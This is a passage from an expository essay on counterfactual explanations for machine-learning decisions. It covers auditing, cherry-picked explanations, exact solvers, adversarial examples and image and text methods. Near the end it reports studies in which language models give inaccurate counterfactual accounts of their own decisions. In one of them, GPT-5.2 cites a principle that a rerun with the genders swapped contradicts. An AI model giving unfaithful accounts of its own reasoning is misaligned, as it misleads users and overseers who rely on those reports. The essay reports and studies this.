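Applicants who pool their letters also need enough people who resemble one another. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study explanations that make a claim about a region around the applicant, for instance that everyone with similar values gets the same decision. Testing such a claim requires other people from that region, so if the region contains a share λ of the population, the number of people needed in the pool grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

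For one simple arrangement of the data, a reasonably accurate linear explanation can provably cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. The proofs do not extend to counterfactual explanations, but the difficulty is at least as great for them. A counterfactual explanation describes a single changed case, so the pool would have to include someone almost identical to that case. Finding such a person would confirm that the explanation is true, but the applicants had no particular reason to doubt that.

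An auditor who can submit her own cases is in a much stronger position. *XAudit* (2022) finds counterfactual explanations "extremely helpful" to an auditor who chooses her own queries and wants to know whether a linear model is sensitive to a particular feature. Bordt and colleagues advise such an auditor to ignore the provider's explanations altogether. She can run her own set of applicants through the model and compare how it treats men and women. This would tell her whether the model discriminates without her having to work out what the provider concealed.

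This is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help a refused applicant unless the provider lets her query the model herself. It also leaves the original question open. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an examiner with the source code and training data could not identify the correct explanation, because a complex model's decision has no single true reason. The examiner could only check that an explanation is consistent with the model.

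### Why rerunning the search is not enough

Requiring providers to publish their code and seeds would let anyone reproduce an explanation, but reproducing it doesn't show whether it was selected from many runs. Suppose Bob's method mentions gender in nine runs out of ten. If he tries 50 seeds, he has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one explanation that leaves gender out. He reports that explanation along with its seed, 37. Alice runs the published code with seed 37 and gets the same result. She now knows that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, but she has learned nothing about the other 49 runs.

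Besides changing the random seed, a provider can try different distance measures, different starting points or a longer search, and then describe the version it liked as if it were the only one. These other choices remain even when the method has no randomness. Hinns and colleagues conclude that auditors can verify whether an explanation conforms to a stated procedure, but not whether the provider has disclosed everything it tried.

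### Rules fixed in advance

They therefore propose fixing these choices before the provider sees any results. Each sector would agree on a standard for which models and explanation methods providers may use, which features may change, and how explanations are ranked. Providers would have to declare their seeds in advance or combine the results from several seeds in a fixed way. The standard would also fix the length of the search, because a provider that can stop whenever it likes can stop at a convenient answer. They recommend measuring that length in steps, since the number of steps completed in a given time depends on the computer.

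A fixed rule can still give applicants different kinds of answers. It could require the bank to ask each applicant which changes would be hardest for her and to rank the candidate explanations accordingly. The rule would then determine only how the bank uses the preferences she states.

Someone still has to check that providers follow the rule, and banks do not want to hand over their models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a cryptographic solution. The bank first commits to its model's weights and the settings of its explanation method, so that it cannot change them later and nobody else can read them. With each explanation, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed model and followed the procedure. The customer can check this proof without seeing the weights.

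Their system also prevents either side from choosing the seed. The bank commits to a random number in advance, the customer sends another with her request, and the sum of the two determines the random choices in the search. Bob would therefore gain nothing by trying 50 seeds in private.

The system is built for LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple linear model around the case. For neural networks with only two layers of 16 units, a proof took up to about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. One version first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision, which is a basic counterfactual search, and its proofs took just under five minutes. This suggests that the approach could work for counterfactual explanations of small models.

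How well the rule works depends largely on who writes it, but evidence from p-hacking suggests that committing in advance helps even when people try to get around it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) considers researchers who classify data with a language model and can adjust its set-up until they get the result they want. It proposes that they register one set-up in advance and run it on the next eligible model. Researchers could still register whichever set-up had worked best on the current model. Doing so made registration slightly less effective in some settings, but it still prevented much of the p-hacking.

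That protection exists because the researcher cannot test the set-up on the model that will count. But a bank that writes its own rule can try several rules on past applicants, using the same model that the rule will later explain, and commit to the one whose explanations mention gender least often. It would then never need to select an explanation in an individual case.

Goethals and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on the methods, give the people affected by the decisions a say, and require audits by bodies that have no stake in the outcome. This will take time, so they want regulators to demand full disclosure of methods and settings in the meantime, though they accept that disclosure leaves some room for manipulation. Banking regulators have begun to consider the subject. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is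 owned by central banks, discusses how they could respond to models that are hard to explain. Existing rules on how banks manage their models cover explainability only "at a very high level", according to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*. A standard that specified a distance measure and a set of seeds would need to be far more detailed.

A public rule that every bank follows can still hide the main reason for a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mostly because of age, but who would also have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. If the rule allowed explanations to cite only changes that a person can make, every bank would report the debt and the income. An auditor could reproduce each explanation, and none would count as cherry-picked, but applicants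 would not learn that age had counted most.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim first to help people understand the decision, but they do not specify a method for finding them. A more modest fix would be a second rule that excludes no features, for people who want to contest a decision.

A rule about explanations also leaves the provider free to choose its model, unless the rule covers that too. Equally accurate models can require different changes to flip a prediction, and a simple explanation may exist for one but not another. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear model offered many ways to flip a prediction by changing one feature, while a random forest of about the same accuracy offered none. If a bank chooses such a model for the explanations it gives, an examiner would find it hard to argue that the choice was wrong, because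 the model predicts well. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could train a model to make biased decisions and give innocent-looking explanations of them, in which case their system would correctly certify that the provider had followed the procedure.

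## Which tabular data and model types the methods handle poorly

The model a bank chooses also determines which search methods it can use. Interpretable Machine Learning matches search methods to types of model. Methods that follow the slope of the model's score need a score that changes smoothly. Integer programming, which searches over whole-number choices and can prove that it has found the best one, suits linear models. Methods that use only the model's outputs work on any model, but they usually can't tell whether a closer counterfactual exists. Whether the UK guidance is right about datasets and functions therefore depends on the kind of model and data.

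### Decision trees and forests

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with three small decision trees and approves anyone who gets at least two votes. One tree votes yes if income is above €32,000, another if it is above €36,000, and the third if the applicant has been in her job for more than three years. The applicant with €30,000 and two years in her job gets no votes. Another €1,000 or another month in the job would not change that, because the number of votes changes only when a threshold is crossed.

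A search that follows slopes fails on a model whose score changes only in jumps. In the 2017 formula, the penalty for missing the target score has zero slope between the jumps, however large λ is. Only the distance term has a slope, and following it leads back to the original application, so the search never moves away from it.

The same thresholds make an exact search possible. They divide income into three ranges and years into two, which gives six boxes, and the trees treat every case within a box alike. The search only has to compare the nearest edge of each box, using the earlier MADs of €10,000 and two years:

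| Income | Years in job | Votes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €32,000 | Up to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| €32,000 to €36,000 | Up to 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Above €36,000 | Up to 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Up to €32,000 | More than 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| €32,000 to €36,000 | More than 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Above €36,000 | More than 3 | 3 | 1.1 |

The nearest approved case has an income just above €36,000.

A forest of 100 trees has far too many boxes to list. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of rules. The solver chooses one range for each feature and one leaf in each tree. The ranges must meet the conditions on the path to each chosen leaf, and the leaves' scores must together produce the desired decision. The solver discards whole groups of combinations that break a rule or can't beat the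 best answer so far, and it finishes when it has proved that no closer counterfactual exists. Axel Parmentier and Thibaut Vidal had encoded the same problem as an integer program in 2021, a year after the UK guidance came out.

Khouna and colleagues compared a constraint solver with an integer program on ten datasets. For forests of 100 trees, each with up to five levels, that vote with confidence scores, the constraint solver's median time ranged from 1.4 seconds on student records to 11.6 seconds on spam emails. The integer program took between 5.8 and 61.9 seconds. Both found the best answer and proved it was the best within 15 minutes in more than 99% of cases. For forests whose trees cast plain votes, a solver based on Boolean logic was usually faster than either.

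For forests of this size, the old restriction no longer applies if whoever runs the search can read every threshold and leaf score, which the bank can do but an outsider who sees only decisions cannot. The proof matters because, as Khouna and colleagues point out, approximate methods for forests have returned changes more than ten times as large as necessary. With an error of that size, the bank would tell an applicant who needs €6,000 more to find €60,000. They add that the errors can vary between applicants, so that one gets nearly the smallest change and another gets a far larger one.

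### When the smallest change is hard to find

Linear models pose little difficulty. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu published an integer program for them in 2019, and when every feature is a yes or a no, sorting the features by weight is enough to find the smallest change. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a guarantor, 3 for a permanent job, 2 for a savings account and 1 for a phone contract, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. For an applicant with none of these, the procedure adds the largest items first. A guarantor and a permanent job give her 7 points, and no single item is enough, so the smallest change has two parts. The same procedure would work for thousands of features.

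In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is, for several model types, to determine whether changing at most k yes/no features can flip a given decision. For linear classifiers and single decision trees, a computer can do this in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. In a tree, it works upwards from the leaves and records at each branching point the fewest answers the applicant would have to change to reach a favourable leaf below.

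They proved that the question is NP-complete for neural networks with several layers. A proposed answer is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Their proof uses a known hard problem called vertex cover. Imagine a town that wants to post guards at road junctions so that every road has a guard at one end or the other, using as few guards as possible. A small network can represent this. It has one yes/no feature per junction and one hidden unit per road, which computes

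max(0, 1 − u − v)

where u and v are 1 if the junctions at the two ends have guards and 0 if not. The unit gives 1 for an unguarded road and 0 otherwise, and the network says yes only if all the units give 0. With no guards anywhere, it says no. The smallest change that flips this decision is the smallest set of guards, so anyone who could always find the first quickly could also find the second. This network has only one hidden layer, and Barceló and colleagues note that the problem is already hard for networks with few layers.

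The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every network (unless the common belief is wrong), but it does not show that any particular bank's network is difficult. It also covers only yes/no features. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, report that researchers have barely explored the problem's complexity for continuous features such as income. For many slope-following methods, nobody knows how far the answers are from the best one.

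The same survey cites a 2015 result by Zhicheng Cui and colleagues that puts forests among the models for which counterfactuals are hard to compute in the worst case. But solvers now handle forests of 100 trees in seconds, so worst-case difficulty may have little bearing on ordinary cases.

Artelt and colleagues also prove that accepting an approximate answer does not always help. For networks with one hidden layer, forests and nearest-neighbour models with yes/no features, no fast method can guarantee a total for the 2017 formula within even an exponentially large factor of the lowest possible one.

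Amgoud and Cooper show that finding any valid changed case can be hard when the model is an arbitrary logical formula. A method that fails to find one can do very badly on the 2017 formula, which penalizes missing the target score. This is less of a problem for a bank, because it already has approved applicants on file and each of them is a valid changed case. If there are 20 yes/no features, copying an approved applicant changes at most 20 of them, while the best answer changes at least one. The copy therefore changes at most 20 times as many features as the best answer.

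A 2018 result that Artelt and colleagues cite is more relevant to the bank. It shows that no fast method can guarantee a change within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of units in the network. For 1,000 units, that factor is about 7. Artelt and colleagues conclude that a reasonable explanation is often a better goal than the closest one, and that some types of model may be unsuitable for applications that need the closest.

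### Speed and validity in practice

Ignatiev and colleagues tested how these limits affect ordinary data. They compared a logic-based solver with three common search methods on the same 3,755 decisions for which they had counted tied changes. They used their original models, which were boosted trees, and a small neural network trained on each dataset. One of the three methods, Growing Spheres, draws random cases at increasing distances from the original until one gets a different decision, then undoes the unnecessary changes.

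| Method | Trees: valid | Features changed | Seconds | Networks: valid | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 5.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| 2017 search | 92.2% | 20.6 | 41.1 | 89.4% | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| Logic-based solver | 100% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 100% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The numbers of features changed and the times in seconds are averages. On datasets with more than two classes, DiCE and the 2017 search had to run once for every alternative class, which adds to their times. Comparing the number of features changed also puts the 2017 search at a disadvantage, because it minimizes the total size of the changes instead. Stefanowski warns that studies introducing a new method generally show it doing better than older ones on selected measures, and this comparison comes from the study that introduced the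 solver.

DiCE did nearly as well as the solver without using the model's internals. The solver stays fast by not searching for the answer that changes the fewest features. It guarantees only that every change in its answer is necessary, so another answer may change fewer features. DiCE changed fewer than the solver in about 13% of the tree cases and 20% of the network cases.

The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and at most 1,121 weights, yet the exact solver took 28 seconds on the slowest one. Wachter and colleagues were considering networks with more than ten million weights, and these results don't show that an exact solver could handle one. For large networks, a provider can get a valid explanation from almost any search method, but without a guarantee that no smaller change exists.

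### Categories, mixed data and many columns

The distance in the 2017 formula covers only numerical features. A category such as occupation has no natural order, so software usually replaces it with one 0/1 column per value, a method called one-hot encoding. Exactly one of these columns must be 1. In the tests by Khouna and colleagues, this encoding turned the 11 features of the Adult census data into 41 columns.

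When a category such as occupation is encoded as one 0-or-1 column per value, a gradient-based search can change all the columns slightly and produce a person coded as 0.6 nurse and 0.4 teacher. Running the search once for each permitted value, as Wachter and colleagues did for race, quickly becomes impractical, since three categories with ten values each would need 1,000 runs. A constraint solver needs only one extra rule per category, requiring exactly one of its columns to be 1.

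Genetic algorithms also handle mixed data. They keep a population of changed cases, combine and alter them at random, and carry the best into the next round. Artelt and colleagues call such methods the most popular choice for categorical features. In an example from Interpretable Machine Learning, a genetic algorithm found 69 valid explanations for a credit applicant after 200 rounds. All 69 shortened the loan, and many also reduced the amount. The algorithm scores candidates on several measures of quality at once, but it isn't guaranteed to find the valid explanation nearest to the applicant's original data.

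Searches can now run on mixed data, but measuring the distance between categories remains a problem. One-hot encoding makes every change of occupation equally large, so retraining from nurse to surgeon counts the same as moving from nurse to midwife. The provider can set the distances instead, but a solver will then prove that its answer is the smallest change under those distances even if they are badly chosen. With hundreds of occupations, someone would have to set thousands of distances, and they would differ from person to person.

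Approximate methods handle large numbers of columns better than exact ones do. Fernández-Loría and colleagues explained decisions that used 10,822 Facebook likes, whereas the datasets in the two solver studies had at most 60 columns. The constraint solver was slowest on the spam data, which had 57 numerical features.

### Regions with no real cases

The nearest changed case may lie in a region with little or no training data. The model's score there is unreliable, and an applicant who resembled that case might be unlike anyone the bank has lent to. In 2019, Thibault Laugel and colleagues proposed calling a changed case justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same decision, without crossing the decision boundary. A case that fails this test lies in an isolated region that may be an artifact of the model.

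Khouna and colleagues used a different plausibility test, an isolation forest. It splits the data at random and flags the cases that take the fewest splits to isolate, which tend to be unusual. They set it to flag 10% of the training data. Without any plausibility rule, the nearest changed case passed 96% of the time on Adult, but only 22% on a breast cancer dataset and 18% on a wheat seed dataset.

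When they made the test a condition of the search, every explanation passed. The median time rose to between 9 and 43 seconds, which is short enough for most lenders. Artelt and colleagues note that a plausibility rule can make the search hard even for a linear model if the rule is a neural network. Extra conditions can also leave no explanation to report, as in Amgoud and Cooper's example of restricting the search to features that a person can change.

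Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible may also hide faults in the model. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, finds that a narrow focus on plausibility can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. For example, it would be useful for a bank's engineers to know that their model would approve a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job, but a search that returns only realistic applicants would never show them this. Altmeyer proposes looking first for explanations that are faithful to how the model behaves, and using them in training so that the model learns to give plausible ones.

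### Features that move together

Some implausible counterfactuals arise because the search treats dependent features as independent. For example, a health model might use both weight and body-mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A woman who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 85 kg has a BMI of 29.4. The search might return a counterfactual that changes her result by lowering her BMI to 24 but keeps her weight at 85 kg, which would require her to be 1.88 m tall.

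When the provider knows the formula, it can have the search calculate one feature from the other. With her height fixed, the BMI is her weight divided by 2.89, so the advice becomes to reach a weight of about 69 kg. The wheat data have a similar problem, because their seven measurements include each seed's area, its perimeter and a compactness score calculated from both. This may be one reason why so few of the nearest changed cases were plausible.

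Taking a better-paid job can mean losing seniority, but no formula links the two. To account for such effects, the search would need a causal model, which providers seldom have. Artelt and colleagues found no results on how hard the search becomes with causal rules, and called this "alarming". Khouna and colleagues leave causal rules, and costs that depend on several features together, to future work. This restriction has changed the least since 2020 of all those on tabular data.

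The logic-based solver provides a partial safeguard. It reports which features to change and which must keep their current values to guarantee the new decision. The remaining features can take any value. For the bank's original formula, it would report that an income of €35,000 is enough if the applicant keeps her two years in the job. She would then know that changing employers is a risk, although the solver has no information about why people lose seniority.

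How much this helps depends on the model. On average, 58% of the features were free to vary for the boosted trees but only 17% for the networks, where about one explanation in five held for only a single changed case. Ignatiev and colleagues raised the networks' free share to 22% and cut the single-case explanations to 12% by moving the changed case further from the decision boundary. An applicant refused by a network would still have to keep most of her circumstances exactly as they were.

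### Overshooting the target

An applicant can also be refused for making a larger change than the advice called for. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that approves applicants with two to four years in a job but refuses those with five.

This is easy to fix for forests because the solver works with ranges. It can show that approval holds from two years up to the next threshold, and the bank can pass on both ends of the range. The logic-based certificates for networks don't solve the problem because they hold each changed feature at one exact value. The bank can run the network on some larger values, but a finite number of tests can't rule out a refusal between them.

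A bank can remove the problem altogether by training its model to be monotonic, so that more income or more years never lowers the score. It can then also search quickly for a counterfactual by setting every feature to its most favourable value and restoring the original values one at a time, keeping a change only if undoing it would bring back the refusal. With 20 features, this takes about 20 runs of the model and leaves no unnecessary changes.

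Artelt and colleagues therefore list monotonic models among the easy ones. But the result of this search depends on the order in which it undoes the changes, and it may not be the smallest possible change. The network of guards and roads is monotonic, because an extra guard never leaves a road unguarded, yet its smallest change is no easier to find.

Monotonicity also suits only features for which the better direction is known in advance. Higher income, for example, plausibly always helps an applicant. But a lender may have sound reasons to distrust both very short and very long loans, and forcing the model to favor one direction would make its predictions worse. For such a feature, the lender would do better to leave the model unconstrained and report the full range of values that would change the decision.

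## Why images, text and language models are harder

When the search that gives a loan applicant usable advice is run on a photograph, it tends to return one that looks identical to the original. This is because an image has tens of thousands of pixels, and each means almost nothing by itself. A lender knows in advance that more income should help an applicant, but nobody knows whether a brighter pixel should make a photograph look more like a zebra.

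### The smallest change is invisible

Suppose a classifier takes a photograph of 256 × 256 grey pixels, each with a shade from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It multiplies each of the 65,536 shades by a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001 and adds up the results. One photograph's total is 6.5 too low to get a different label. Moving every pixel one shade in the helpful direction adds 6.55, which flips the label, and no viewer would notice the change. Switching a single pixel between black and white adds at most 0.0255, so flipping the label this way means visibly changing 255 pixels. Measured by straight-line distance, this visible change is about 16 times as large as the invisible one. If the search instead measures size by adding up the changes in shade, the two are almost equal.

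An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Since 2014, researchers have studied such inputs mainly as a security weakness, and they disagree about why small changes so easily cause neural networks to err. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) summarizes several theories. One is that the networks behave much like the weighted sum above. Another is that the altered images fall where the network had no training data. A third is that the network uses patterns that predict the label but that people don't perceive. If the third theory is right, the scatter of pixels correctly explains what the network relied on, but people can't interpret it.

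### Mathematics or meaning

Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically the same and differ in what their features mean to people. A person can make sense of "your income was too low", but not of "this pixel was not red enough". Wachter and colleagues had accepted that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought two things set it apart: attackers use distances that spread a change over many features, and the altered images could not occur in the real world. Browne and Swift reject both arguments. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is as sparse as a change can be and still explains nothing. Altered images also fool classifiers after someone has printed and photographed them, so they can occur in the real world.

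Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, support the mathematical half of this. They prove that on a linear model, with straight-line distance and a suitable λ, the 2017 search and a standard attack called DeepFool make the same change:

change = (m / ‖w‖²) × w

Here w is the list of weights, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and m is how far the score falls short. If we measure the bank applicant's income in units of €10,000 and her employment in units of two years, their median absolute deviations, the weights are 0.2 and 0.1, and the sum of their squares is 0.05. She is 0.1 short, so the formula multiplies each weight by 0.1/0.05 = 2. This gives €4,000 more income and about five more months in the job, the same changes an attacker would calculate to fool the bank's model.

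The 2017 search and two attacks agreed nearly as closely on neural networks trained on census and reoffending data. They ranked the features by size of change in almost the same order, with average correlations between 0.92 and 0.97.

Freiesleben still thinks the two differ by definition, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A program that read handwritten digits without ever making a mistake would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The search could still turn a 3 into a 9, but the result would really be a 9. Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example can be further away, though this difference is smaller. The meaning of the features doesn't distinguish the two either, because someone can attack a lender's model by claiming to own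 two more pets than she has.

This definition is sound, but the search formula contains no term for the correct label, so somebody has to judge each result. That is easy with a photograph, but nobody knows whether an invented loan applicant would have repaid. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, found a "fine line" between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples even with decision trees trained on credit data. One refused applicant would have got the loan with more than £100 in savings, but also with no savings account, or if the lender hadn't known whether there was one, even though someone who leaves that question blank is no more likely to repay.

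Browne and Swift still have the better account of why image explanations fail. They propose changing the network's internal computations instead of the image's pixels. An explanation might then be that the network would have labelled a building a car if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. This requires units with clear meanings, but researchers have found some units that respond to cats, foxes and cars alike.

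### Using a generative model to keep the change realistic

The usual remedy is a generative model, which has learned from many pictures how to produce new ones. Some methods compress the photograph into a short list of numbers, change those numbers and turn them back into a picture. Others use diffusion, which adds random noise to the photograph and then removes it in steps, while the classifier steers each step towards the other label. *FiRe* (2026) credits DiME with introducing this approach. The result should be a visible change, such as a closed mouth turning into a smile.

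Steering is also difficult because it usually needs a classifier that works reliably on noisy images, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. They instead build a classifier into the generative model, using concepts that a person can switch on and off.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for handling conflicts between the two models. The method adds some noise to a compressed version of the photograph, then removes it in 20 steps. At each step, the generative model gives a direction towards a natural-looking picture and the classifier gives a direction towards the new label. If these conflict, CLEAR splits the classifier's direction into a part that directly opposes the generative model's direction and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the part at right angles and weakens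 the opposing part, or removes the opposing part entirely once the angle between the two directions reaches 120 degrees. It edits only the area the classifier responds to most and copies everything else from the original.

Zeng and colleagues tested it on photographs of celebrities, using one classifier for smiling and another for age. The table shows the share of labels flipped and the FID, which compares the statistics of the edited pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID means more realistic pictures.

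| Method | Smile: flipped | Smile: FID | Age: flipped | Age: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 97.0% | 18.7 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.04 | 99.4% | 4.92 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 99.6% | 4.43 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 100% | 4.11 |

CLEAR was also 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. By these measures, the criticism that the methods fail on images no longer holds.

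These measures leave out a lot, however. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) rejects FID because it evaluates a whole set of images rather than the single explanation a person receives. It also rejects closeness scores because they favor many small, scattered changes that are uninformative to the viewer.

### Two models in one picture

More seriously, the finished picture depends on both the classifier and the generative model. Suppose a smile classifier uses only the cheeks. The generative model has learned that raised cheeks go with an open mouth, so it changes both, and a viewer will reasonably conclude that the classifier also uses the mouth. The picture does not show which model caused which change.

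CLEAR's way of settling conflicts makes this worse in one respect, because it weakens the part of the classifier's direction that leads away from natural pictures. An engineer would want to know if the classifier relies on an unnatural pattern, but evidence of such a pattern is the evidence CLEAR is most likely to remove. Altmeyer's objection to demanding plausible loan applicants applies here too.

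A realistic counterfactual can also be an adversarial example. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that a counterfactual method and an adversarial attack have the same objective if they search through the same generative model and may change every feature. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that even a realistic change may exploit a quirk of the classifier that doesn't reflect how it behaves elsewhere, and finds that most methods, including DiME, have no safeguard against this.

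Some methods partly address these problems. The 2026 work that rejects FID discards any flip that a separately trained classifier does not reproduce. This removes flips that depend on one classifier's quirks, but it could also hide a genuine fault that only the first classifier has. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) instead ties the search more closely to the model being explained, so the results look plausible only if that model has learned what realistic data look like. In the smile example, a simpler check would be to paste the original mouth back in and run the classifier again. If the label stays flipped, the change to the mouth was not needed.

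### Words have no halfway point

Text is a different problem from images because a search can't change a word slightly, the way it can brighten a pixel. It has to replace whole words, such as "dull" with "lively", and run the model again. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 200,000 one-word replacements and 18 billion two-word ones. Most of these are nonsense, and a model's response to nonsense is little evidence of how it treats real sentences. Removing words, as Martens and Provost did, needs far fewer trials but can also leave broken sentences. Providers can use a language model to write fluent replacements, but then the explanation again depends on two models.

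There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between sentences. Deleting "not" from "I would not watch it again" reverses the opinion, although only one word changes. "Once was enough for me" expresses the same opinion as the original sentence but shares no words with it.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how much of the text an edit changes and how similar the edited text is in meaning to the original. When a large Llama model rewrote film reviews to reverse its own verdict on them, it succeeded 82% of the time, yet the rewritten reviews scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. The score barely reflected the changes that reversed the verdict, probably because the reviews were still about the same films.

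### Asking a language model what would have changed its answer

A user can ask a large language model for a counterfactual explanation instead of searching for one. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* and found that models sometimes had trouble producing counterfactuals, and that their later predictions often didn't match the counterfactuals they gave.

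Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used three small tables of invented cases, written out as sentences. In one, a model predicted from a house's floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The other two concerned income and heart disease. Each table had between 1,600 and 1,936 cases and covered every permitted combination of values. The researchers collected the model's prediction for every case, so they could look up the smallest change that would reverse it. They then asked the model to revise each case so that it would have predicted the opposite, and checked its prediction for the revised case in a new conversation.

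They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. When they asked only for a change, the answers were usually valid but far too large. All of o3's changes flipped its prediction, but on the house data they went further than necessary by 42% of the largest possible distance. When asked what would make a house expensive, 46% of the time o3 gave the biggest house in the table, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That answer flips the prediction but tells the user almost nothing. Across all models and tables, only 3% of answers were the smallest possible change.

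When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the answers were usually too small. On the income data, the average share of answers that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The answers that did flip it were close to the boundary, but only 15% of all answers were the smallest possible change, and no model got above 32% on any table. An answer that fails to flip the prediction is worse than an oversized one, because a user who believes it has learned something false.

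The researchers ruled out some simple causes. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable across 50 rewordings of the question, and 91% of its failed answers failed under every wording. Arithmetic wasn't the problem for the strongest models either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four cases when asked to. But in 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning, it never tried to predict its own response. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

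### What newer studies add

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, but to text, and got better results. They tested models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest models reversed their own answers 4% to 51% of the time and the largest 87% to 94%, and each doubling in size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. This does not overturn the 2025 result, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" is easier than finding the exact floor area at which a prediction flips. Nobody knows the smallest possible edit to a film review, so the successful edits may also have been larger than necessary. The models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, were no newer than those in the 2025 study.

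In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for ordinary explanations rather than counterfactual ones, then had five other models guess how the explaining model would answer a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation cut wrong guesses by 11% to 37%, so these explanations carry some information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations left all five models guessing wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men, explaining that swerving into four women would mean taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

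The same study found that a model's own explanations helped 2 to 4 percentage points more than another model's on the study's measure, which suggests some self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict the effects of changing a prompt and found no sign of self-knowledge, because each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. The tasks and models differ too much for either result to refute the other.

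### Testing the model instead

Karvonen and colleagues also show how much work it takes to compute an explanation. They asked a model called Gemma to describe a short program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating model then edited the prompt repeatedly and reran Gemma after each edit. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

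Measurements show that renaming the inputs nearly removes the error. The explanation that the names misled Gemma is an interpretation, and Karvonen and colleagues do not treat such interpretations as established. A counterfactual that a language model states about itself has less support than either the measurement or the interpretation until someone runs the changed input. GPT-5.2's talk of active measures sounded like a principle, but one rerun showed that the answer depended on who would die.

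A bank that used a language model to assess loans could still let it propose the explanation, provided the bank ran the changed application through the model before sending the letter. This would catch changes too small to change the decision, but not changes larger than necessary. To reduce those, the bank could move each value back towards the original and rerun the model until the decision changed back, much as it would search a monotonic model. A rewritten film review has no intermediate values, so the only option is to put the original words back a few at a time, which soon produces sentences that nobody would write.

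## Why one counterfactual does not show how features interact

Running the changed case through the model confirms that a counterfactual explanation is true, but shows little about the rule behind the decision. Two lenders that treat people very differently can truthfully give the same explanation.

Suppose one lender uses Model A, which approves anyone with an income of at least €40,000. Another uses Model B, which requires €40,000 from women who work part-time and €30,000 from everyone else. Both lenders refuse a woman who works part-time and earns €35,000, and each tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of €40,000. Both statements are true, and no smaller raise would have been enough under either model. But Model A applies the same rule to everyone, while Model B would have approved a man with her income and hours.

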